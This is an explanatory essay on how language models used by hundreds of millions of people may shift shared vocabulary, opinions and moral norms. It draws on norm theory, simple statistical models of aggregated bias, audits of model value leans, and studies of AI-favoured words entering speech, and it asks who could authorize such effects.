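# How widely used language models shift shared language, opinion and moral norms, and who may authorize it

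## What a cumulative norm effect is, and why users' consent does not cover it

A cumulative norm effect is a change in a society's shared rules of behaviour that builds up from many small influences on individuals. Schools, advertising and television can have such effects. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer possible source, because a handful of companies now supply advice and draft text to a large part of the world's population. One conversation may change a user's wording or opinion very little, but if these changes mostly point the same way, they could alter how a whole society speaks and judges. Many people who never used a chatbot would then live with the result.

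### The models and their users

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) explains that the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The model then adds that token and predicts again. Because this procedure favours likely continuations, common phrasings and views tend to crowd out rare ones.

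After this first training, a model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, the later stage, the developer trains the model to behave in chosen ways. Typically the developer has it imitate sample answers, then collects people's judgments about which of two answers is better and trains the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This stage involves decisions about what makes an answer good, such as how blunt or cautious it should be and whether it should take a side when someone asks about a marriage. Some developers also publish a model specification, a statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its own document a constitution. A specification records what the developer intends, but the model may not behave as intended, or may lean in ways that nobody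 wrote down or wanted.

A shared bias is a tendency of a model's outputs to lean the same way across many conversations, whatever the cause. Incidental influence is a change in a user's words, opinions or values that was not a goal of either the user or the model. A company that sets out to sway its users is doing something more familiar, and easier to condemn, than a company whose model happens to produce certain words or kinds of advice more often.

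OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly active users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. The companies count users differently, so the table also includes estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which uses one method for every app. Both sets of figures in the table come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

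| Chatbot | Developer's own count | Sensor Tower estimate of monthly users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | 1 billion monthly, August 2026 | 662 million |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | no figure |
| Claude (Anthropic) | none published | 245 million |

None of these figures is a count of distinct people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, according to which a person with two accounts, or with two devices and no account, can appear twice. Google's own figure for Gemini in May 2026 was 900 million, well above Sensor Tower's. Even the lower estimates put the audiences in the hundreds of millions, which is enough for the argument about norms.

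Those audiences also cross cultures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, and that relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes an OpenAI study in which about 28% of conversations asked for guidance and another 28% for help with writing. Guidance includes tutoring and how-to questions, so conversations about how to live are a much smaller share, though still a great many given how widely ChatGPT is used.

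### What a social norm is

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. This definition comes from the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, and it is useful because it distinguishes things that people ordinarily group together as "norms".

Suppose one partner in a couple has a good job offer in another city and the other partner cannot move. Behaviour is what people in that position do, such as the share who accept the job. Approval is what each person privately thinks they ought to do. Expectation is what people believe about one another, and Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do ("most people I know would take it"). A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one should do ("my friends would think me foolish to turn it down"). On Bicchieri's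 account, a social norm exists when enough people know that a rule applies to a situation and prefer to follow it if they hold both expectations, but not otherwise.

Not every widespread habit is a social norm. Nearly everyone in a cold country wears a coat in January, but they would wear one even if nobody else did. A moral conviction that someone would act on even if the whole town opposed it is not a social norm either. Conversely, a norm can persist even though most people privately dislike it, because each assumes the others support it.

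An experiment that finds chatbot users changed their minds has measured approval. Showing that a norm has moved takes a further step, because norms depend on what people expect of each other. A model could also shift a norm without changing anyone's view of right and wrong. If users believe a chatbot's statement that most couples in their position now choose the job, their empirical expectation has changed, which weakens one of the two supports of the old rule.

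### How small influences add up

Suppose a million couples facing this choice put it to the same model. Each couple gets sensible questions, considerations on both sides and a final suggestion, but the answers lean very slightly toward taking the job. The direction is invented, but a lean of this kind is plausible. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, which describes a research review by the social psychologist Yalda Daryani and colleagues, reports that models' answers tend to favour individual freedom and fairness and to put less weight on tradition, authority and community.

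The smallness of each influence is the first thing to get clear about. Score every couple's final inclination from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to take the job), and write the score of couple *i* as

L*ᵢ* = 50 + b + e*ᵢ*

where b is the push from the model's shared bias and e*ᵢ* stands for everything that differs from one couple to the next: the salary, the state of the relationship, a sister's opinion. Let b be half a point, and let the e*ᵢ* average zero with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. For any one couple the model's push is a twentieth of the ordinary variation. They could not detect it, and neither could a friend who read the whole conversation.

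Across the million couples, the half-point pushes don't cancel, because they share a direction. If the e*ᵢ* are independent of one another, they largely cancel, and their average is typically about 10 divided by the square root of a million, or one hundredth of a point. The average push is still half a point, which is fifty times larger. If the scores follow a bell curve and a couple takes the job whenever its score is above 50, then about 52% take it, where 50% would have without the push. The push therefore changes the decisions of some 20,000 couples, and there is no way to tell which ones.

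Human advisers have biases too, often far stronger than half a point. But one couple's priest favours staying and another couple's ambitious uncle favours going, so their leanings belong in e*ᵢ* and mostly cancel out in the average. The model's leaning belongs in b because the same trained system answers everyone. Whether real models lean consistently is an empirical question, and users who push back or phrase things differently may get different answers. The influence of a hit television series or a run of magazine articles also belongs in b, because it can push a million couples the same way. Without a comparison group, it would be hard to tell whether the model, the series or the articles moved the average.

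An aggregate effect is the total change that many small influences on individuals produce in a population. It becomes a cumulative norm effect when it reaches the expectations that hold a norm in place, and it then affects people who don't use the model. For example, a nurse who has never opened a chatbot might turn down a promotion elsewhere to stay with her partner. A few years earlier, nobody would have remarked on it. Now slightly more of her colleagues, influenced by the model, have taken such jobs, her manager has started to read a refusal as a lack of seriousness, and her friends ask her to explain herself. Her choice has become harder to make, even though she has had no contact with the model.

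Language models can affect people like the nurse through the text itself as well as through expectations. People match the tone and wording of those they talk with, so even someone who only reads or answers AI-generated messages can be affected, as Sourati and colleagues note in their review. In USC Dornsife's account, Morteza Dehghani, who co-authored that review and guided Daryani's, describes a loop in which model outputs become part of shared knowledge and developers then train the next models on that knowledge.

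The size of any actual shift is much less certain than the arithmetic. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) warns that with billions of people turning to chatbots, even subtle effects could produce large changes over time. This is a conjecture about society, since the experiment followed only its 53 participants and not the people around them. It also tested deliberate persuasion, using a chatbot instructed to shift participants' moral judgments. The 2% in the invented example came from an assumed b. If the true value is a tenth as large, or if users' friends and families pull them back afterwards, the aggregate effect may be too small to matter.

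### What a user can and cannot agree to

A person who signs up for a chatbot accepts terms of service, a contract between the user and the company. Few people read these terms closely, which is a real weakness, but the problem here would remain if everyone did. A user who has studied every line and knows that the model leans a little toward careers can agree to the conversation and to the risk of coming away with a different opinion, because that opinion is the user's own. But the norm about partners and jobs belongs to everyone who lives under it, including the nurse, and no user has the standing to accept a change in it on her behalf.

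Even if every adult in the country consented, each would have agreed only to their own exchanges with the model, and none would have been in a position to accept or refuse the combined effect. A person who closes their account still lives among people whose expectations have changed. Similarly, a patient can accept fluoride tablets from a dentist, but however many patients do so, adding fluoride to the town's water supply still requires a decision by a body entitled to act for the town.

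Users' consent cannot make a developer's influence on norms legitimate, but this does not show that the influence is illegitimate, because it may not need permission at all. Novelists, preachers and parents also change norms without asking the people who will live under them, and a free society does not make them apply for permission. Anyone who thinks developers are different has to say why. The most likely answer is that a single decision in post-training can affect a billion people's conversations at once, and in private, where no reader can compare the replies and argue back as critics do with a novel. Whether that difference is enough to require authorization, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it, is one of the main points in dispute.

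Some of the open questions are factual. Do models from one developer lean the same way across millions of conversations? Do users pick up the models' words, opinions and moral judgments, and do the changes last after the conversation ends? Do the changes spread to people such as the nurse, or do they fade among the other influences on a person's life?

The remaining questions are about what is right. Derek Parfit and other philosophers have asked whether acts that make no noticeable difference one by one can be wrong because of what they do together, and a half-point push on a million couples is such a case. If it is wrong, it is not obvious whether the developer, the users or nobody in particular is responsible. The new norm might also be better than the old one. The nurse's grandmother may have had no promotion to turn down, because the norms of her day kept her from applying. We therefore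 need a way to tell damage from moral progress, and from ordinary drift to customs that are neither better nor worse than the old ones. If this kind of influence does need permission, it is also unclear whether a legislature, a regulator or an assembly of citizens could give it, or whether no one could, since the users live in nearly every country.

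## How one developer's policy gives millions of conversations the same bias

The half-point push on the million couples was an assumption. Real pushes come from choices a developer makes before any user types a question. The developer makes most of these choices once for each version of a model, and they apply to everyone who uses that version.

### Where value choices enter

The text used in the first stage of training already carries values. If it contains far more English than Yoruba, or more self-help than scripture, some answers become likelier than others, even if nobody at the company has a view on the matter. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces one such difference in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during post-training. Developers usually build these from an existing language model.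 When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The researchers found a matching split in the underlying language models before any post-training.

The model next learns to imitate sample answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four small models during this training and asked each copy value-laden questions. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, its probability of giving a neutral reply about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions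 and answers, it became no more neutral, and its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 points. A developer might choose between two such collections purely on how useful the resulting assistant is, and unintentionally affect its stance on immigration.

The developer decides who compares the model's answers in the next stage of training and what instructions these raters get. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raters from mostly Western and educated populations will reward one set of cultural assumptions. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models tuned on human feedback leaned toward the opinions of liberal, high-income and well-educated Americans. But ratings may matter less than this suggests. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard rating data usually changed a model's stances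 little, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same side. A rater choosing between two replies that both encourage the couple to take the job can't teach the model to encourage staying. Training on pairs that the researchers built to differ in stance did reshape the model's values.

The mathematics of this stage also helps early leanings to survive. In the standard version, which Christian and colleagues set out, training approximates the following rule for how likely the model is to give answer *y* to question *x*:

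P_after(*y* | *x*) = P_before(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · R(*x*, *y*)) / Z(*x*)

Here R is the reward score, β sets how strongly the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers have the same score, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ratio between their probabilities does not change. Where the raters are indifferent, the training text and the sample answers therefore determine how likely each answer is relative to the other.

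Training can also use written principles. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites answers using these principles, and its comparisons between answers replace some of the human ratings. The value choice is at least written down in plain words. A principle about respecting the user's autonomy would probably lead the model to ask each partner what they want before asking what their parents expect.

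A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a product places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Changing it requires no training, so one new sentence can immediately alter every reply. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured the effect of one such sentence on the social network X. Users there can click "Explain this post" to get an explanation from Grok, a model made by xAI. They rebuilt the feature from its published prompt and had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, which produced 1,170 claims. On pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. On pro-life posts, most claims were supportive and only 4% opposed the post. They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The tilt toward pro-life posts remained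 statistically significant unless they removed the guideline that asks for "truthful and based insights" that challenge "mainstream narratives". Seventy-eight posts on one topic is a small sample, but the guideline applies to posts on any subject.

The default is what the model does when the user hasn't specified anything. Few people asking about a marriage say whether they want a verdict or a list of considerations, so the product's design determines which they get. The layout of the task can also change the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Asked the same question again, the models contradicted themselves in 4 to 13% of cases. When the researchers changed only the layout, for instance by asking for the explanation before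 the verdict, the verdicts agreed 67.6% of the time. A company's choice of layout can therefore affect the verdicts all its users receive.

### Why human advice partly cancels out

The priest who favours staying and the uncle who favours going cancel out only to the extent that their leanings are unrelated. Suppose there are N advisers, each with a leaning that averages zero and has variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), and let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated leanings to 1 for identical ones. To get the variance of their average, add up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s², and divide by N². The result simplifies to

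r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/N

More advisers shrink the second term. The first term does not contain N at all.

With s = 1 and a million advisers, the variance is one millionth if r = 0, and the average typically differs from zero by 0.001. If r = 0.25, the variance is just above 0.25 and the average typically differs from zero by about 0.5, five hundred times as much. That is about the same as for the average of four independent advisers, and adding another billion correlated advisers would barely reduce it.

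Human advisers are not independent either. They read the same newspapers and attend the same churches, so their errors cancel only partly. Even a correlation r of 0.01 makes the average of their advice stray by 0.1s. But when a million people consult one model, they in effect share one adviser, and r is close to 1 wherever the model treats them alike. The average then strays by nearly the full s. Random variation in the replies and differences between users' questions lower r by an amount that has to be measured. The formula describes only the advice, not what people do with it.

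### Measured biases

The main experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether language models share a bias when they help people write. Nine models from five families drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested topics. They were explicitly told to keep the writer's voice and meaning, so they should not have changed the writer's stance. An ensemble of classifiers scored each human text and its edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers measured bias as the difference between the two scores. The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, since few users would publish a post that reversed their view.

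The edits were still biased, with one Gemma model shifting posts by a statistically significant amount on every topic analysed, and toward "in favour" on all of them except atheism. The other models gave broadly similar results. Because the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, some of this shift may reflect a tendency to make any post sound more enthusiastic rather than a political position. A model's stated opinion was also a poor predictor of its edits. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a favourable opinion but edited posts in the opposite direction.

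Chatbots giving advice can also favor whatever policy is already in place. *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (ScholarPeer, 2026) describes a dilemma from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

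The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this sort, varied the trade-off in each from 1% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, and framed each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots produced 28,800 responses in total. The chatbots said to go ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. People have a status quo bias too, but the models' may be stronger. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) studied models' answers to moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed inaction more often than human participants did, even when acting might have helped more people.

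This bias favours whatever is already in place, so its direction varies. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway, where such cars are common, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. A model with this bias could slow a change in norms that was under way without pushing every country toward the same norm. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in recommendations about recipes or home heating.

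Models can also narrow the range of what people read without favouring a side. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 systems. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured diversity as the exponential of the entropy of these groups, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. The most diverse system, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621 per topic, while the top 40 pages of a Google search averaged 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but the figures make Google 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 about 16% less varied than Google.

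Wright and colleagues also found that diversity had risen over three years in most model families, and that it rose further when a system could retrieve web pages. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, what the models wrote about local people and events matched English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language edition. In the formula, a narrower stock of claims raises r because different users get the same points, but it doesn't show the direction of any bias in those points.

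Audits have found that language models' values lean in a particular direction. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that the parents oppose, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the same country's answers in the World Values Survey, a large international poll. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated picture of the country. On whether to challenge a manager, the models were more deferential than the surveys would predict.

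The size of that gap should be treated with some caution because it was calculated by subtracting a rescaled poll answer from a machine's rating of a piece of advice, and a 3 may not mean the same on both scales. The differences between countries and between dilemmas are more reliable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) used the survey questions themselves to place models on a map that sorts countries by how far people value self-expression over survival, and secular over traditional authority. Two of the 12 models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including Chinese models, all fell in the self-expressive half, where Western countries cluster. Yet changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from one another. In 42% of the usable pairs of model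 and question, the noise was larger than the differences between models. This casts more doubt on any ranking of the models than on the lean they share.

### When the model mirrors the user

Models also adapt to the person asking, which complicates the assumption so far that a model pushes everyone the same way. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, adding a sentence such as "I am from India" made all three models' advice markedly more collectivist. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models were shown the same dispute from opposing sides and affirmed both in nearly half of the cases. A wife and husband who each consult the chatbot about the job offer might both feel vindicated.

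In the example of the couples, mirroring means that the model adds to whatever inclination a couple brings. Let m be the strength of this effect. The score then becomes

L*ᵢ* = 50 + b + (1 + m) · e*ᵢ*

With m = 0.2, the spread of scores grows from 10 points to 12. If b is zero, each score stays on its own side of 50, so no couple changes its decision, but all become surer of what they already favoured. If b is half a point, about 51.7% take the job, slightly fewer than the 52% without mirroring. Mirroring therefore mainly reinforces the differences between users, unless the population already leans one way. If couples start at an average of 60, mirroring alone raises the average to 62, which strengthens the majority's custom.

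Real models only partly mirror their users. Much of the 0.76-point individualist gap comes from conversations in which the user had named a country, so the models' adjustment to that country was too small to close the gap. Models don't reliably flatter users either. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which the narrator denied any wrongdoing, the models often blamed the narrator more. Retelling a dispute from another point of view, with the facts unchanged, flipped 24.3% of the verdicts, so some of what looks like agreement with the user may be sensitivity to how the user tells the story.

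### How far rival models agree

Users who distrust one chatbot can switch to another, but this helps only if the other leans differently, and in several of these studies it mostly didn't. ScholarPeer reports that the choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation in the status quo experiment. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, Claude and GPT-5.4 differed in individualism by only 0.017 standard deviations. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's written principles about autonomy help explain Claude's score, but they can't fully explain it if a rival without that document scores the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues think overlapping internet data may be why the models they tested edited posts so similarly. Different models may also affect users similarly. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini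 moved people's value priorities in closely aligned directions.

The models agree only roughly, however. Gemini leaned toward individualism about half as much as the other two. Prompts in the user's own language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist. The ten models on Nguyen and Ahmad's map all fall in one half of it but are widely scattered there, and the Llama and Gemma families differ over freedom and love. X's guideline shows that a company can also give its product its own lean with one line of text.

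The variance formula can be used to estimate how much competition reduces the shared bias. Suppose three companies each have a third of the users, and each model's lean has a standard deviation of 1. If the leans are unrelated, the average push across users has a standard deviation of 0.58. If the leans correlate at 0.9, it is 0.97, almost the same as the 1 under a monopoly. The studies above compare average leans and don't estimate this correlation, so we don't know where the real market falls between 0.58 and 0.97.

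## How model vocabulary and style enter human language

A bias that many models share can affect norms only if people pick it up. Vocabulary is the easiest place to check, because researchers can count the words that models heavily overuse, most famously "delve". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews studies that trace this overuse to training on human feedback rather than to the original training text, making it another result of post-training. Presumably nobody at OpenAI set out to make people say "delve" more often, so its spread would be incidental influence.

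A rise in these words can have several causes. Sometimes a model wrote the text. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that almost 10% of the roughly 3,000 motions in the Swedish parliament's last session contained AI-assisted passages, and that no member disclosed it. Those members may talk exactly as they did before. In other cases, a model polished a person's draft, or a person who had encountered a lot of model output started using its words without a model's help. Only in the last case has the person's own language changed. Trott, in *Language models and language change*, makes a similar distinction between encountering more machine-written text and internalizing its habits.

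Written text rarely reveals which of these happened. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a biomedical database, were processed with a language model. The best evidence about speakers therefore comes from recordings of people talking.

### What people say aloud

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, began by measuring which words ChatGPT favours. They gave several versions of it human-written texts, from scientific abstracts to emails, with requests such as "Please polish this text". They then compared the share of documents containing each word before editing (p_human) and after it (p_GPT):

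score = ln[p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

A score of zero means ChatGPT uses a word about as often as people do. In scientific abstracts, "delve" scored above 4, so ChatGPT's editing multiplied the odds of finding it by more than fifty. "Comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" all scored above 2.5.

The researchers then transcribed 360,445 academic talks from YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes, about 740,000 hours of audio. To estimate how common "delve" would have become without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of the frequencies of other words, chosen to match the frequency of "delve" over time before ChatGPT's release. They drew these words from those close in meaning to "delve" with scores near zero, because ChatGPT should not have affected their use. They repeated this with the 100 nearest synonyms regardless of score, and again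 with random words, and got consistent results for "delve".

In the talks, the use of "delve" diverged from its control after the release. The gap was larger when the researchers set the break at the actual release date than at earlier dates. Use of many of the twenty highest-scoring words grew by roughly 25 to 50% a year, while use of others did not change and none fell significantly. In the podcasts, use of "delve" rose significantly in science and technology, business and education, but not in religion or sports.

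*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined unscripted conversation in 1,326 episodes of 17 popular podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Each podcast contributed the same number of episodes from before 2022 as from after it. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 20 occurred in the transcripts. Fourteen of these became more common after 2022 and six became less common. The table shows some of them.

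| Word | Uses per million words, before 2022 | After 2022 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | yes |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | yes |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | no |
| groundbreaking | 3.20 | 1.89 | no |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | yes |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | yes |

These words are rare. At 150 words a minute, a listener would have heard "delve" about once every 38 hours of speech before 2022 and once every 26 hours afterwards.

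By the researchers' weighted average, the 20 words became about 23% more common, while 87 synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. But that average limits how much common words count. The frequencies they list add up to 214 uses per million words before 2022 and 223 after, a rise of only 4%, and "align" accounts for about three quarters of that rise. As Anderson and colleagues point out, people may say "align" more because they now talk about aligning AI with human values. Apart from "align", a few uncommon words clearly became more common, which is much less than a general move toward the models' vocabulary.

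### News, essays and ideas

Similar words have spread in print well beyond English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) split up to 100,000 news sentences per language into halves, had an OpenAI model complete the first halves, and compared its endings with the real ones. The model overused verbs meaning "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek then compared how often the twenty most overused words in each language appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of baseline words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including German (up 71%) and English (up 26%), and less common in eight, including Japanese and Korean.

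A model may have written or edited any of these articles, so the study cannot show that journalists' own vocabulary changed. Models also differ in which words they overuse. The OpenAI model's ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini.

Models also make writing more uniform in style. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. They reported that this reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50%, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical distance from the average shrank by about 11 to 29%. In one case, Llama 3's corrections to the syntax and grammar of the abstracts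 made their complexity more varied, though by the main test this was not significant.

The 21 to 50% figure describes what happens to a text that goes through a model, not how much a society's writing has narrowed. To study the broader change, Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news over several years. They found that variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, but it had already been falling in the abstracts, and the amount of AI-written text did not reliably predict the decline in local news.

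AI suggestions can make writing more uniform by moving it toward one culture's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did, which suggests that the Indians' writing shifted more.

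Better grammar does not explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. Some of the change was in content. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another who had suggestions wrote about lights, sweets and a time of "happiness and warmth". But GPT-4o supplied about half of the characters in the Indian participants' assisted texts, and the experiment did not test how they wrote afterwards.

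*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that AI suggestions brought participants' texts closer to the suggestions in wording and structure, beyond verbatim copying. The effect was strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer. It also seems to matter how much of the work people hand over. In a randomized trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users' essays clustered together, whereas people who only asked the model for advice or information wrote more like participants without the model. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

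*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies, found that people who create with AI produce ideas, designs and texts that are less varied in meaning. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small effect, about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.334). The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport.

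A few of the studies gave participants a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas still tended to be more alike. This comes closer than the other writing research to showing a change in the participants themselves. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Other explanations for the rise

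Many of the words that models favour were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. In Juzek's data on ten languages since 2012, average use of three groups of such words was fairly stable, perhaps rising slowly, until 2022 and then climbed steeply. Models may therefore be amplifying existing fashions. The synthetic control in the study by Yakura and colleagues accounts for a steady earlier trend, because the control has to match that trend. It can't rule out that a word was about to become popular anyway, as "awesome" did in the 2000s. But it would be quite a coincidence if many unrelated words spread for other reasons just after ChatGPT's release, and most of them were words that ChatGPT favours.

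Prepared scripts are a harder problem. An academic may read out a talk that a model drafted, and *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) raises the same possibility for speeches in parliament. Yakura and colleagues added podcasts for this reason, keeping only those with at least two speakers and four exchanges between them. But they checked for these exchanges in a ten-minute slice from the middle of each episode, so a host's scripted introduction could still be included, and an introduction is a natural place for "delve". Anderson and colleagues listened to a sample episode of each podcast, but acknowledge that some advertisements and prepared questions remained in their data. When a word occurs only three or four times in a million, a few scripted lines can noticeably change its measured frequency.

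The mix of speakers can change too. Anderson and colleagues matched the number of episodes, but the later episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast were much longer, so by their word counts the show supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% after. Juzek's news collection draws on different sources in different years, which may explain some of the declines, and it does not record which source each sentence came from. Baseline words only partly correct for such changes. If a collection came to include more business news, for example, "innovative" would probably rise more than an ordinary word.

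None of these speech and news studies identified which speakers or writers had used a chatbot. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Sourati's co-author Morteza Dehghani says that the writing of people who don't use chatbots is changing too. That may well be true, but showing it would require following the same people for years and recording how much model output each of them encounters. ChatGPT has probably made some words more common in educated English speech, but how much it has changed the speech of the wider population is unknown.

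### Avoiding words that sound machine-made

Once people recognize a word as typical of a chatbot, they may stop using it. Anderson and colleagues report that use of "delve" in PubMed abstracts fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. They speculate that writers may avoid the word because it has acquired a stigma.

The models had also changed. Yakura and colleagues found that editing by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing in an abstract by more than 300, while editing by the later GPT-4o multiplied them by only about 40. Some of the decline could therefore come from scientists who use a newer model and have never thought about the word. Others may delete "delve" from a draft and keep the rest of the model's prose.

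Avoidance also works only on words that people notice. Juzek cites research in which the publicized words declined while other words that models favour kept rising. People need practice to notice machine-written text. Trott describes a test in which five people who often wrote with language models identified machine-written articles 92.7% of the time, while four with little experience did so 56.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

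Someone who stops using "delve" to avoid sounding like ChatGPT has still changed their language because of ChatGPT. If they stop because they expect colleagues to think less of them for using it, and they see colleagues avoiding it too, then avoiding the word is a small social norm.

### From words to values

The growth rate of a rare word is weak evidence of how far a model could move someone's values. Saying "meticulous" doesn't commit anyone to a view about marriage or careers, and people pick up words easily, often without noticing. Yakura told Scientific American that he realized he was using "delve" more about a year after ChatGPT came out. A moral conviction usually depends on more, including a person's upbringing, interests and friends. Anderson and colleagues worry that people could absorb beliefs from models the way they absorb words, but their data cover only words. Testing this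 would require experiments that measure opinions directly.

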